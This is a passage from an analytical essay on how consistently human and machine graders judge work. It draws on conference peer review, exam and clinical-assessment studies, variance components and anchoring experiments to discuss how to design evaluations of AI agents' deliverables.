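Huang used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each paper, and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of decisions. Huang then tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers, the model predicted 21.9% disagreement, below the observed 26.6%. Adding some randomness to the final decision raised the prediction to 25.7%. But making the reviewers roughly twice as noisy gave almost the same prediction, 25.6%, so we can't infer how noisy individual reviewers are from a disagreement rate alone.

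Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled the scores that reviewers gave before discussion. In their simulation, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers that the first set accepted in 2023 but only 47% in 2027, compared with 32% if the conference had chosen at random. Huang used final scores and found no robust trend up to 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the final scores.

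First-round agreement fell between 2023 and 2025 because papers' average scores became more alike. Fewer papers got clearly high scores and more gathered around the threshold, so the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell by only about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05, so reviewers had not become more erratic. The ICC calculated from these variances fell from 0.24 to 0.19.

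Graders could similarly disagree more often as agents improve, even if they are as careful as before. When an agent usually produces complete, nearly professional work, most of its deliverables are close to the threshold, where disagreement is more likely.

Most of the deterioration between 2026 and 2027 came from changes to the procedure. The average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1, and ICLR reduced its rating scale from six levels to four. With so few possible scores, 21% of the simulated papers had the same average as the last paper accepted, and the model chose among them at random. An acceptability judgement has only two levels, so it discards even more information about how close each deliverable came to passing.

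### What carries over to agents' work

The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 accepted 206 and 195 papers. A conference has a limited number of places, so a lenient committee can't accept many more papers than a strict one. NeurIPS asked its 2014 reviewers for absolute judgements, as Cortes and Lawrence note, but the committees still had to choose which papers got a place. The limit on places hides most of the level noise between committees, so the disagreements that remain are mainly about which papers are best.

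Unlike a conference, an evaluation of agents usually doesn't limit how many deliverables graders can accept, so a strict panel lowers the pass rate directly. The NeurIPS experiments are therefore weak evidence of how far a pass rate might move if an evaluator hired different graders. But a conference must also choose among many papers of similar quality. Accept-or-reject verdicts are easier on a benchmark with a fixed professional standard if most deliverables are well above or below it.

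Peer reviewers also judge whether work is new and important, which a client ordering a ring doesn't need to do. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed particularly poorly about a proposal's significance and innovation. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 for significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers, depending on the kind of reliability. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, perhaps because they could count publications and past grants, and they can agree on those counts even if the counts don't identify good research.

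Peer review is a closer parallel for agents that write research proposals or reports than for agents that fix software or model rings. It probably overstates how much graders would disagree about software fixes and ring models, because graders can compare these with a brief and often test them. The developers who judged whether machine-generated patches were correct had an average kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.17 for journal reviewers.

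Editors sometimes want reviewers to disagree. An editor may choose a specialist to check the methods and a generalist to judge the broader interest, and Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who regard too much agreement as a sign of badly chosen reviewers. An evaluator of agents could likewise choose a jeweller and a 3D artist if a client needs both kinds of quality. The two experts would then be judging different things, so not all of their disagreement would be error.

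Conference reviewers are usually unpaid volunteers, so paid or better-qualified graders might be more consistent. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which a few highly expert readers each assessed every grant proposal in their field for a small fee. Their ratings of the researchers had a reliability of 0.88 with an average of 4.3 readers, which implies about 0.63 for one reader. But the trial changed the readers' expertise, their pay and the number of proposals they read, so we can't tell which change helped.

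Expertise alone may do little to make reviewers agree. In the study with the hypothetical funding line, it made no difference to how often they agreed about funding. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree*. The factors they examined included reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, and most of the effects they found were small.

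Graders of agents' work don't always take more care than volunteer peer reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a conference review takes three hours, for a paper that may have taken months. Relative to the time the original work took, the GDPval graders spent far longer than peer reviewers do, but the Remote Labor Index graders were closer to them.

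## What educational and clinical assessment shows about graders and tasks

Authors usually have only a few papers in peer review, so it is hard to separate an author's ability from the quality of one paper. Exam boards can set each student several tasks and have more than one person grade each answer. This lets them measure how much the student, the task and the grader each contribute to a score. The standard method is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963.

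### Splitting a score into parts

A student's exam score would have been different with other tasks, other graders or another day. Generalizability theory estimates how much scores vary with each of these. To apply it to AI evaluation, put the agent in the student's place:

score = overall average + agent + task + grader + (agent × task) + (agent × grader) + (task × grader) + remainder

Each term after the overall average has its own variance, called a variance component. Terms with a "×" are interactions. For example, agent × task is how much better or worse an agent does on one task than its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict.

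| Term | Example | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent does better work in general | None: this is what the evaluation measures |
| Task | Every agent finds ring models harder than logos | None from graders |
| Agent × task | An agent good at spreadsheets is bad at 3D models | None from graders |
| Grader | One grader is stricter about everything | Level noise |
| Agent × grader | A grader dislikes one agent's writing style | Pattern noise |
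| Task × grader | A jeweller is strict about rings and lenient about logos | Pattern noise |
| Remainder | A grader dislikes this particular ring, or is tired | Pattern and occasion noise together |

What counts as error depends on how people use the score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners' answers, distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error includes only the components that can change a ranking, while absolute error also includes those that move everyone's score up or down. ICCs for consistency and for absolute agreement differ in the same way.

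### Essays graded without a common standard

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 people grade the same 300 essays by first-year college students. The graders were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The study was meant to show how much people disagree when nobody controls the grading.

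There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the essays received at least seven of them. No essay received fewer than five. With 53 graders, a single unusual grade is enough to widen the range an essay receives, so the median correlation between two graders, 0.31, is a better measure of agreement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an evaluator would have to average the grades of about nine such graders to reach a reliability of 0.8. Even that estimate leaves out level noise, the differences in how harsh graders are on average, because correlations don't capture it.

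More than half of the variation in grades was random or specific to one grader. Most of the systematic differences in standards came from five "schools of thought". An evaluator who hired graders from only one school would see them agree well and could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

### Short tasks and trained graders

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about graders. They analysed practical tests, such as children using batteries and wires to work out what was inside sealed boxes, Marines giving CPR and Navy mechanics reading engine gauges.

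Shavelson and colleagues found that the interaction between person and task was the largest source of error in all five of their main datasets. For example, a child who did well on the task with batteries might do badly on the one testing paper towels. This interaction accounted for 82%, 49% and 48% of the variance in three school datasets, 60% in the Navy and 55% in the Marine Corps. Differences in graders' severity, and the interactions of grader with person and grader with task, were zero or negligible. The researchers concluded that one well-trained grader may be enough, but that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take between 8 and 35 tasks, depending on the test.

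The agreement in the military tests is unsurprising, because graders marked each step of a task right or wrong, which left little room for personal judgment. But the graders of the maths answers also agreed, and they used a holistic six-point scale on which 4 meant "acceptable", so holistic grading can be consistent when the work is short.

Graders also disagreed more than "negligible" suggests. In a statewide California science test, three graders scored each written answer from 0 to 4. They were about equally severe overall, but about 14% of the variance came from disagreements about particular answers, which are counted in the residual variance. These disagreements mattered little because they average out over many answers.

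Some of the apparent variation between tasks may also be variation between attempts. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 students do two science tasks in May and again in October. The stable part of the interaction between student and task accounted for 32% of the variance, and the part that changed between occasions accounted for 59%. A follow-up article, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, recounts the objection that most studies can't separate these two sources of variance because students usually do each task only once. An evaluation that runs an agent once on each task has the same problem.

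### A clinical exam with 862 graders

Doctors who trained abroad and want to work in Britain's National Health Service take an exam with 18 short stations. At most of them, the candidate treats an actor playing a patient while one grader watches. The grader scores three skills, for a total out of 12, and separately gives one overall grade from 0 to 3. Homer (2022) analysed 313,593 station results from 17,604 candidates in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*.

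| Source of variance | Score out of 12 | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Station | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Grader | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Exam sitting | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Remainder | 66.5% | 75.9% |

On the score out of 12, graders differed more in severity than candidates did in ability, and on the overall grade they differed almost as much. The graders had been trained and met before each exam to agree on standards. Those who were strict on one measure also tended to be strict on the other, with a correlation of 0.76. Severity therefore looks like a fairly stable habit, although some of the correlation may arise because each grader gave both marks after watching the same performance.

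The large remainder is hard to interpret. Candidates rarely repeated a station, and graders rarely returned to one, so Homer could not estimate the interactions. The remainder includes differences in how well each candidate did from station to station, as well as graders' reactions to particular candidates.

The exam still works reasonably well because every candidate meets many graders. A second analysis, *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023), compared actual results with estimates of what a typical grader would have given. By these estimates, about 5% of results at a single station were passes that should have been fails, and about 5% were fails that should have been passes. Over the whole exam, these shares fell to 0.4% and 3.3%. The estimates come from a statistical model, not a measure of candidates' true ability, so the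 comparison covers only errors due to differences between graders.

### The same grader twice

If a grader marks the same work twice with independent errors, the variance of the difference between the marks is twice the variance of occasion noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, occasion noise has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

*Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* compared graders' marks for live performances in a medical school exam with marks for videos of the same performances. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* and reported no systematic difference for graders who scored the same students both ways. Watching a video therefore didn't make graders stricter or more lenient on average. This result doesn't measure occasion noise, because a grader who gave half the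 students five points more on video and the other half five points less would also show no systematic difference.

*The development, reliability, and validity of the Facilitator Assessment Tool* describes a more direct test, in which assessors of a parenting programme rated the same recorded session twice, three weeks apart. But the study had time and money for only one recording per country, which is too few to show how consistent an assessor would be across good and bad sessions.

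Repeat judgements by an AI model can make it look more consistent than it is, although they seem easier to collect. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the machine judges' repeat judgements were at first exact copies, because the software had stored the first answer and returned it again. A human grader who remembers the first verdict could also appear more consistent than they are.

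### Do tasks matter more than graders for agents too?

The finding that graders hardly matter comes from short tasks with detailed scoring guides, and it doesn't hold even for all short tasks. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) gives estimates from the medical school exam at Keele University, which had ten-minute stations. About 47% of the variance did not come from graders, compared with 86% in the California science test. Keele's graders had to judge how a student talked to and examined a patient, which is harder to specify in a scoring guide than a written answer about rocks or leaves.

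Agents' deliverables are much longer than either, and graders often judge them without a detailed guide. The estimated kappa for GDPval, between 0.30 and 0.40, is close to the 0.31 correlation between the essay graders. This comparison is rough because kappa and correlation are different statistics, but it suggests that the level of agreement among GDPval's graders is closer to that of the essay graders than to that of the trained graders in California.

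Tasks probably matter a lot for agents as well. The Remote Labor Index has tasks ranging from jewellery to bathrooms, while the California test covered only science for schoolchildren, so the interaction between agent and task could easily be larger than the interaction between student and task was in that test. The effects of graders and tasks may both be large, and it isn't known which is larger.

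GDPval's repeated attempts and multiple graders would let OpenAI separate the variation between tasks, attempts and graders. A published table of these variance components would be more useful to other evaluators than a single agreement figure.

### How to spend 300 hours of grading

If an evaluator can pay for 300 hours of expert grading and each verdict takes an hour, is it better to grade 300 tasks once or 100 tasks three times?

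If the agent attempts each task once, the tasks and graders are random samples, and each grader marks an equal share of the work, then:

error variance of the mean = (task + agent × task) / number of tasks + (grader + agent × grader) / number of graders + (task × grader + remainder) / number of verdicts

Each name here stands for the variance of that term, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the agent's average score. "Number of graders" is the total number of different people who grade, regardless of how many of them grade each deliverable.

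The answer depends on the variance components. The table below gives two sets, one from the California science test and one from the Keele exam. Neither set comes from grading agents' work, but they are useful as extremes.

| Component | California | Keele |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (student in the original) | 29% | 9% |
| Task | 9% | 17% |
| Agent × task | 48% | 21% |
| Grader | 0% | 14% |
| Remainder | 14% | 39% |

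The agent × grader and task × grader interactions were about zero in California and form part of the remainder for Keele. To make the two comparable, assume that single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100 in both. The standard errors, in points, are then:

| How the 300 hours are spent | California | Keele |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, all graded by one person | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 tasks, each graded by the same three people | 1.6 | 4.5 |
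| 300 tasks, one grader each, from a pool of 12 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 tasks, three graders each, from a pool of 12 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With the California variance components, graders don't differ in severity, so grading more tasks is better. With the Keele components, relying on one grader works very badly because that person's severity affects every score. In general, three people grading 100 tasks do better than one person grading 300 if the grader variance (grader plus agent × grader) is more than a hundredth of the task variance (task plus agent × task), a condition that is very easily met.

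The evaluator can also use a larger pool of graders. Twelve people who each grade 25 different tasks do at least as well as any other option in the table under both sets of components. For a fixed pool, grading each deliverable three times makes the average slightly less precise, because the pool then covers fewer tasks. But measuring how much graders disagree still requires more than one verdict on the same deliverable.

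The calculation leaves out the work that goes into the tasks. Projects in the Remote Labor Index average 28.9 hours, so 200 extra tasks of that length would represent nearly 5,800 hours of professional work, compared with the 300 hours of grading. Evaluators therefore often have to use the tasks they already have.

When two agents attempt the same tasks and have the same graders, task difficulty, the graders' general severity and the task × grader interaction all cancel out of the gap between the agents' scores. The error variance of the gap is then twice the sum of the remaining terms. With the Keele components, the gap has a standard error of 1.3 points for 300 tasks with one grader and 1.7 for 100 tasks with three graders. These figures assume no agent × grader interaction. If that interaction were 5% of the variance, the standard errors would be about 6.5 and 4.0, and three graders would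 be much better.

### Repeated runs

An agent that attempts the same task twice can produce a good report once and a bad one the next time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) therefore separates variation between tasks from variation between an agent's attempts at one task. Averaging over attempts divides the second kind by the number of attempts. In the budget formula, the agent × task term then splits into a stable part, divided by the number of tasks, and a run-to-run part, divided by the total number of runs.

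Suppose the evaluator has only 100 tasks and a pool of 12 graders, and the California components apply. Grading one run of each task three times gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Grading three different runs of each task once lowers this to 1.3, if the stable and changing parts have the same ratio as in the May and October experiment. The error falls because new runs average out differences between attempts as well as between graders, while regrading the same run averages out only differences between graders.

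The students made their two attempts five months apart, so they could learn or forget things in between. An unchanged AI model can't, so its attempts may differ less. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on each of 26 engineering design tasks. Resampling the runs at random, with the tasks held fixed, gave a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the average score. Differences between runs moved the average by only about 0.01 either way, although resampling just three runs per task tends to understate the spread. Scores on single tasks can vary much more than the average.

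*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how many runs are needed to compare setups of an agent on one task. For example, if a single run has a reliability of 0.5, reaching 0.8 takes four runs. Repeated runs add no information about how the setups would do on other tasks, so they are less necessary in a benchmark with many tasks.

### When more tasks stop helping

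Anand applied generalizability theory to AI benchmarks with machine judges, using 350,000 judgements of short answers. The study measured up to 59 systems, each a model with a particular prompt. With one judge and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking approaches

system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

and can't go any higher. If a judge likes one system's style, that preference is present in every task, so adding tasks doesn't remove it.

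On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the ceiling for one judge was just under the target of 0.80 when the possible judges were six current AI models. Reaching the target would take five judges at 30 questions each. The ceiling fell to 0.60 when Anand added three more judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says who the graders could have been. For human graders, the possible graders might be experienced jewellers or anyone who has taken a short training course.

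Using more judges can even reduce the number of verdicts needed. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges on 30 questions (60 verdicts) reached the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge on 77 questions (77 verdicts). The ceiling also applies to human graders, but it may be higher or lower than in Anand's data, because human experts may have stronger or weaker preferences between agents than AI models do.

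Adding tasks can also make an assessment less accurate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted models' abilities from machine judgements of their answers to easy questions. In at least two cases, the predictions got worse as the number of judged questions grew. The paper suggests that the judges' systematic errors reinforced each other.

The number of graders a study appears to need also depends on whether the analysis tracks individual graders. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated evaluations from existing sets of human ratings. In one dataset, the best number of graders per item rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation kept each grader's habits across items, which produce the same clustering of verdicts that the design effect measures.

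Evaluators can use a pilot to decide how many graders they need. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI models' creativity in drawing, aimed for a reliability of 0.75 for each drawing. Two graders in an earlier dataset had a correlation of 0.39, and at that correlation five graders per drawing would be needed to reach the target. After a pilot with 30 drawings, the benchmark used 12 graders per drawing to allow for uncertainty in the pilot's estimates. This is a sensible precaution if each drawing's score matters. If only each model's average matters, the budget formula favours more drawings and fewer grades for each, as long as the pool of graders stays large.

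### Adjusting for severity

An evaluator who knows how strict each grader is can correct the scores. The usual method is a many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre in 1989. For accept-or-reject verdicts it is:

log(chance of acceptance / chance of rejection) = agent's ability − task's difficulty − grader's severity

When an agent's ability matches a task's difficulty, a grader with a severity of 0 accepts its work half the time, one with a severity of 1 accepts it 27% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 accepts it 73% of the time. For scales with more than two grades, the model adds a term for how hard it is to get from each grade to the next. The model estimates all these quantities together and then calculates what each agent would have scored with an average grader.

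A statistical model can adjust scores for graders' strictness only if the graders' work overlaps, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of a strict grader from that of a weak agent. According to Yeates and colleagues, Linacre suggested that as little as 7% of the data can provide enough overlap if it is well arranged.

Yeates and colleagues tested how much overlap is enough, using the Keele exam. Its 113 students were split between eight separate groups of graders. To connect the groups, graders were also asked to mark four videos of students at their own station, and 76% of them did. Deleting some of the videos and fitting the model again changed the adjustments to students' scores:

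| Videos per grader | Median correlation with the adjustments from four videos |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.52 |

These correlations are inflated because the smaller sets of videos are part of the set of four. Adjustments based on two videos had a median correlation of only 0.58 with those based on the other two. A student's adjusted score therefore depended a good deal on which videos the graders watched.

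Yeates and McCray then simulated exams in which they knew every student's true performance. With 12 stations and four videos per grader, adjustment removed 71% of the error when graders at two medical schools differed in severity by 20% of the scale, and 44% when they differed by 10%. When graders at the two schools were equally severe, adjustment increased the error by about 2%.

Four videos give a poor estimate of a grader's severity. In the Keele data, graders' severity had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the remaining variation in scores had a standard deviation of 2.35. Averaging over four videos reduces the latter to 2.35 / √4, or about 1.2 points, so correcting a grader by this estimate only reduces the error from 1.4 points to about 1.2. With 25 shared videos, the error would be about 0.5.

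An evaluation of agents could get this overlap by having several graders from a large pool mark each deliverable, in changing combinations. If 12 people split the grading of 100 deliverables equally, with three graders for each, every person would grade 25 deliverables that two others also graded. The severity estimates would still have some error, because the other graders are noisy too. A mixed model of the kind Homer used limits the effect of this error by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average.

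Researchers have begun to apply Rasch models to AI graders. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed AI models on a severity scale built from human judgements of hate speech, and found that all of them flagged content more readily than the median human. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted separate models to human and AI graders' scores for text summaries, with a term for how strictly graders mark each aspect of quality.

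In its basic form, the model assigns each grader a single severity for all work, so it corrects level noise but not pattern noise. It would raise all of a strict jeweller's scores by the same amount on the log-odds scale, even those for the logos the jeweller graded leniently. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that severity can also drift over time. A correction based on last year's shared deliverables may therefore be wrong for this year's agents.

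## Experiments on anchoring, order and first impressions

Correcting for severity works best if a grader's strictness is stable. But a grade can depend on what the grader saw beforehand, such as another person's mark, a worse attempt at the same task, or an agent's claim that everything works. Evaluators control much of this influence because they decide what graders see and when.

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to stay too close to an initial value. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described how people who estimate by adjusting an initial value usually adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 45% when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10. A 55-point difference in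 an irrelevant number therefore shifted the median estimate by 20 points, over a third as much.

Three other effects are easy to confuse with anchoring:

- Herding is following other people's opinions instead of one's own information.
- A contrast effect occurs when the previous item shifts the standard, so that an average ring looks poor after an excellent one.
- A halo effect occurs when one feature colours the rest. Kim, in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, defines it as giving more similar ratings across criteria than one should. A grader who likes the lighting in a render might assume that the proportions are right too.

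Hiding other graders' scores prevents herding but does nothing about a halo, which comes from the deliverable itself.

### When the second examiner sees the first mark

Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark the same 200 exam scripts, half of which still had the original marks and comments. Removing these considerably changed how well the examiners agreed with the original marks and with each other.

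*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) repeated the comparison with 200 English scripts, marked out of 40, and 200 Classical Greek scripts, marked out of 60. In each subject, two experienced examiners re-marked some scripts with the first marks visible and others with them removed.

| | English, marks removed | English, marks visible | Greek, marks removed | Greek, marks visible |
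|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the first mark | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Exactly the same mark | 3% | 36% | 17% | 50% |
| Kappa (weighted) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

In both subjects, seeing the first mark reduced the average difference between the two marks by about two-thirds, as would happen if examiners averaged the first mark with their own and gave the first two-thirds of the weight. Seeing the first marks also obscured differences in severity. The English examiners were 3.2 marks more generous than the original markers when they marked blind, but only 0.7 marks more generous when they could see the first marks.

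Some of this influence may be reasonable, because the first examiner's comments can point out something the second would have missed. Vidal Rodeiro's data can't separate useful information from undue influence, and the study doesn't describe the allocation of scripts as random. *Examiners annotations practice and purpose* reports the psychologist Donald Laming's view that earlier marks sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. That would fit the larger gap in English, where the examiners had to judge quality instead of looking for specified answers. If he is right, acceptability judgements are probably especially exposed, because they have no mark scheme.

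For an evaluator who wants to measure reliability, influence of either kind is a problem. Suppose a second grader copies the first grader's verdict in a share s of cases and otherwise judges independently, and both accept the same share of the work. Then:

measured kappa = s + (1 − s) × true kappa

If two graders have a true kappa of 0.3 and the second copies half of the first's verdicts, their measured kappa is 0.65. The copying raises the kappa without making the graders any better at judging the work, and the second verdict adds only half as much new information as it appears to.

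### Reviewers and their own first scores

Graders can also stick to an impression of their own. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students (*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, 2023). Each reviewed the same invented paper.

The paper's main result was an animated chart. Half the reviewers saw the animation, which showed the tool raising a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw a frozen frame, in which the rating had reached only 2.23. After they submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and let them revise their reviews. Because the authors hadn't caused the fault, reviewers had no reason to hold it against the paper.

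| | First score, frozen chart | Revised score | Score from reviewers who saw the animation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores would have been lower than those of the group that saw the animation from the start. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in either the overall score or the evaluation score (p = 0.61 for both). They also calculated how often a random reviewer who saw the animation from the start would score the paper higher than a random reviewer who had revised, where 50% means no difference. The result was 50% for the overall score (95% confidence interval 40% to 61%) and 49% for the evaluation score (38% to 59%).

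The overall scores are weak evidence against anchoring. The frozen chart lowered them by only about 0.5 points, and they varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected. With that much variation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a remaining gap only if it was at least about 0.7 points, so it could easily have missed the gap left by reviewers who didn't adjust at all. The evaluation scores are more informative. Before the correction, a random reviewer from the animation group gave a higher score than one from the frozen-chart group 64% of the time, which is outside the interval for the scores after the correction. So reviewers did adjust, though perhaps slightly too little.

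Reviewers who said they were unsure of their judgement may have anchored more. The figure was 63% among them, but each group had only 13 people, so the interval was wide, from 42% to 83%.

A grader could similarly open a 3D file in the wrong program, see a broken model, and then learn how to open it properly. The trial is some evidence that the grader would revise the verdict, at least when the first impression was plainly a technical mistake and nobody else was watching.

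### Other people's opinions

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion sways the others. At ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, they chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had received differing scores. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and then the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

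Reviewers mostly cooperated. First speakers had given their papers an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, whereas strong herding should have led to more acceptances in the first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher, so a positive opening is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by more than about a point.

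A different experiment, described in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, found that other people's ratings strongly influenced reviewers. Reviewers scored a grant proposal and then saw ratings that supposedly came from other experts, but that the experimenters had randomly set above or below the reviewer's own. After seeing these ratings, 47.1% of reviewers changed their score. In a control experiment, reviewers could revise their scores without seeing any others, and none did.

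These results are compatible. At ICML, reviewers in both groups could read each other's reviews before the discussion, so any influence from those scores affected both groups equally. The trial tested only whether it matters who speaks first. Its reviewers had also already committed to a score. Graders who discuss a deliverable before forming a view might follow the first speaker more readily.

Discussion brought the ICML reviewers closer together. The standard deviation of the scores for a paper fell from 1.1 points to about 0.9. But closer agreement needn't mean better judgement. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of medical care by Hofer and colleagues, in which discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other but no more with reviewers in other pairs. An evaluator who measures agreement after graders have talked would overestimate how well new graders would reproduce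 the result.

### The previous item and the first feature

*Relatively speaking* (2015) found evidence of contrast effects in an experiment with doctors. It randomly divided 61 clinicians into three groups that watched the same videos of performances in different orders. The performances they had already seen influenced both their scores and their written comments.

The effect also appears outside experiments, in data on about 29,000 interviews for a study grant. Chance largely determined which interviewer saw which candidate, and when. Interviewers who had just voted to admit one candidate were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote to admit the next. The effect was strongest when the two candidates were similar, which is a concern for benchmarks where one grader sees several agents' versions of the same project.

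Suppose an evaluator always has graders judge a new agent's work right after an older agent's. If graders accept 40% of the older agent's work, a 6-point contrast effect lowers the new agent's pass rate by about 2.4 points (0.06 × 40). If they accept 5%, the loss is 0.3 points. This bias from the preceding agent is small compared with the differences in severity between graders, but it doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows.

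A score can also shift towards the previous item's score. Essay graders in a large Chinese exam in 2011 tended to give marks similar to the one before, though experienced graders did so less. Because the direction of order effects varies, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for them.

A grader's impression of one piece of work can affect the grade they give another piece by the same person, which is a form of halo effect. In one experiment, 159 university teachers and teaching assistants graded the same piece of writing by a student. Some had first graded a good oral presentation by that student, some had graded a poor one, and some had seen neither. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing significantly higher marks than those who had seen the poor one, and the third group's marks were in between. Similarly, a grader who has seen an agent's polished slides could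 check its spreadsheet less carefully.

Ballard (2017) randomly divided 31 novice graders into two groups and trained them on the same essay rubric, but listed its categories in opposite orders for the two groups. A category's position affected how important graders thought it was, how much attention they paid to it, and how severely they scored it.

### Showing graders a machine's score

Evaluators increasingly have scores from machine judges, which they could show to human graders, perhaps to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar setup with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled the themes in short quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

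Without help, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An evaluator who checks a machine judge against human graders should hide the judge's scores from those graders, or the judge will look far more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers did.

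Teachers did not always resist suggested marks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The page listed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the exercise deserved either 8 or 2. A randomly chosen half read that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and the rest read that it came from an AI system.

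When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from it if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 points away if it supposedly came from AI. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics (p < 0.01). When the fair mark was 2, the source made no detectable difference. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports average gaps of 1.93 points for a colleague's mark and 1.81 for the AI's (p = 0.69).

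The label mattered less than the size of the gaps. Even when teachers believed a colleague had made the 3-point error, their own marks were still nearly 1.5 points from the fair mark. However, nobody graded these exercises without a suggested mark, so the suggestion may not explain the whole gap, and some teachers may have disliked giving a 2.

People can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions and didn't perform better on average when they saw them. In a randomised trial reported in the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, however, students improved their essays more when teaching assistants could edit and use AI-drafted feedback. The trial measured students' revisions, not the accuracy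 of their grades.

Machine graders are also prone to anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) ran 192,000 evaluations in which machine judges scored work from 0 to 5. When the information about a submission included a randomly chosen earlier score, the judges' ratings moved towards that score. All the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would have the same effect. The prompt also labelled the work as a revision and gave the attempt number, which may account for part of the effect.

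### What might anchor graders of agents' work

None of these experiments used long deliverables from AI agents, so what follows is inference.

The most obvious anchor is the reference deliverable, a professional's work on the same task, which evaluators show graders to tell them what standard to apply. But a grader may start to judge how closely the agent's work resembles the professional's instead of whether a client could use it. If the professional's bathroom design has a walk-in shower, a good design that keeps the bath could look like a mistake. An outstanding reference might also make adequate work look poor. To measure these effects, an evaluator could have graders assess work by a second professional that is known to be good, show the reference to a random half of them, and compare how often each half rejects the work.

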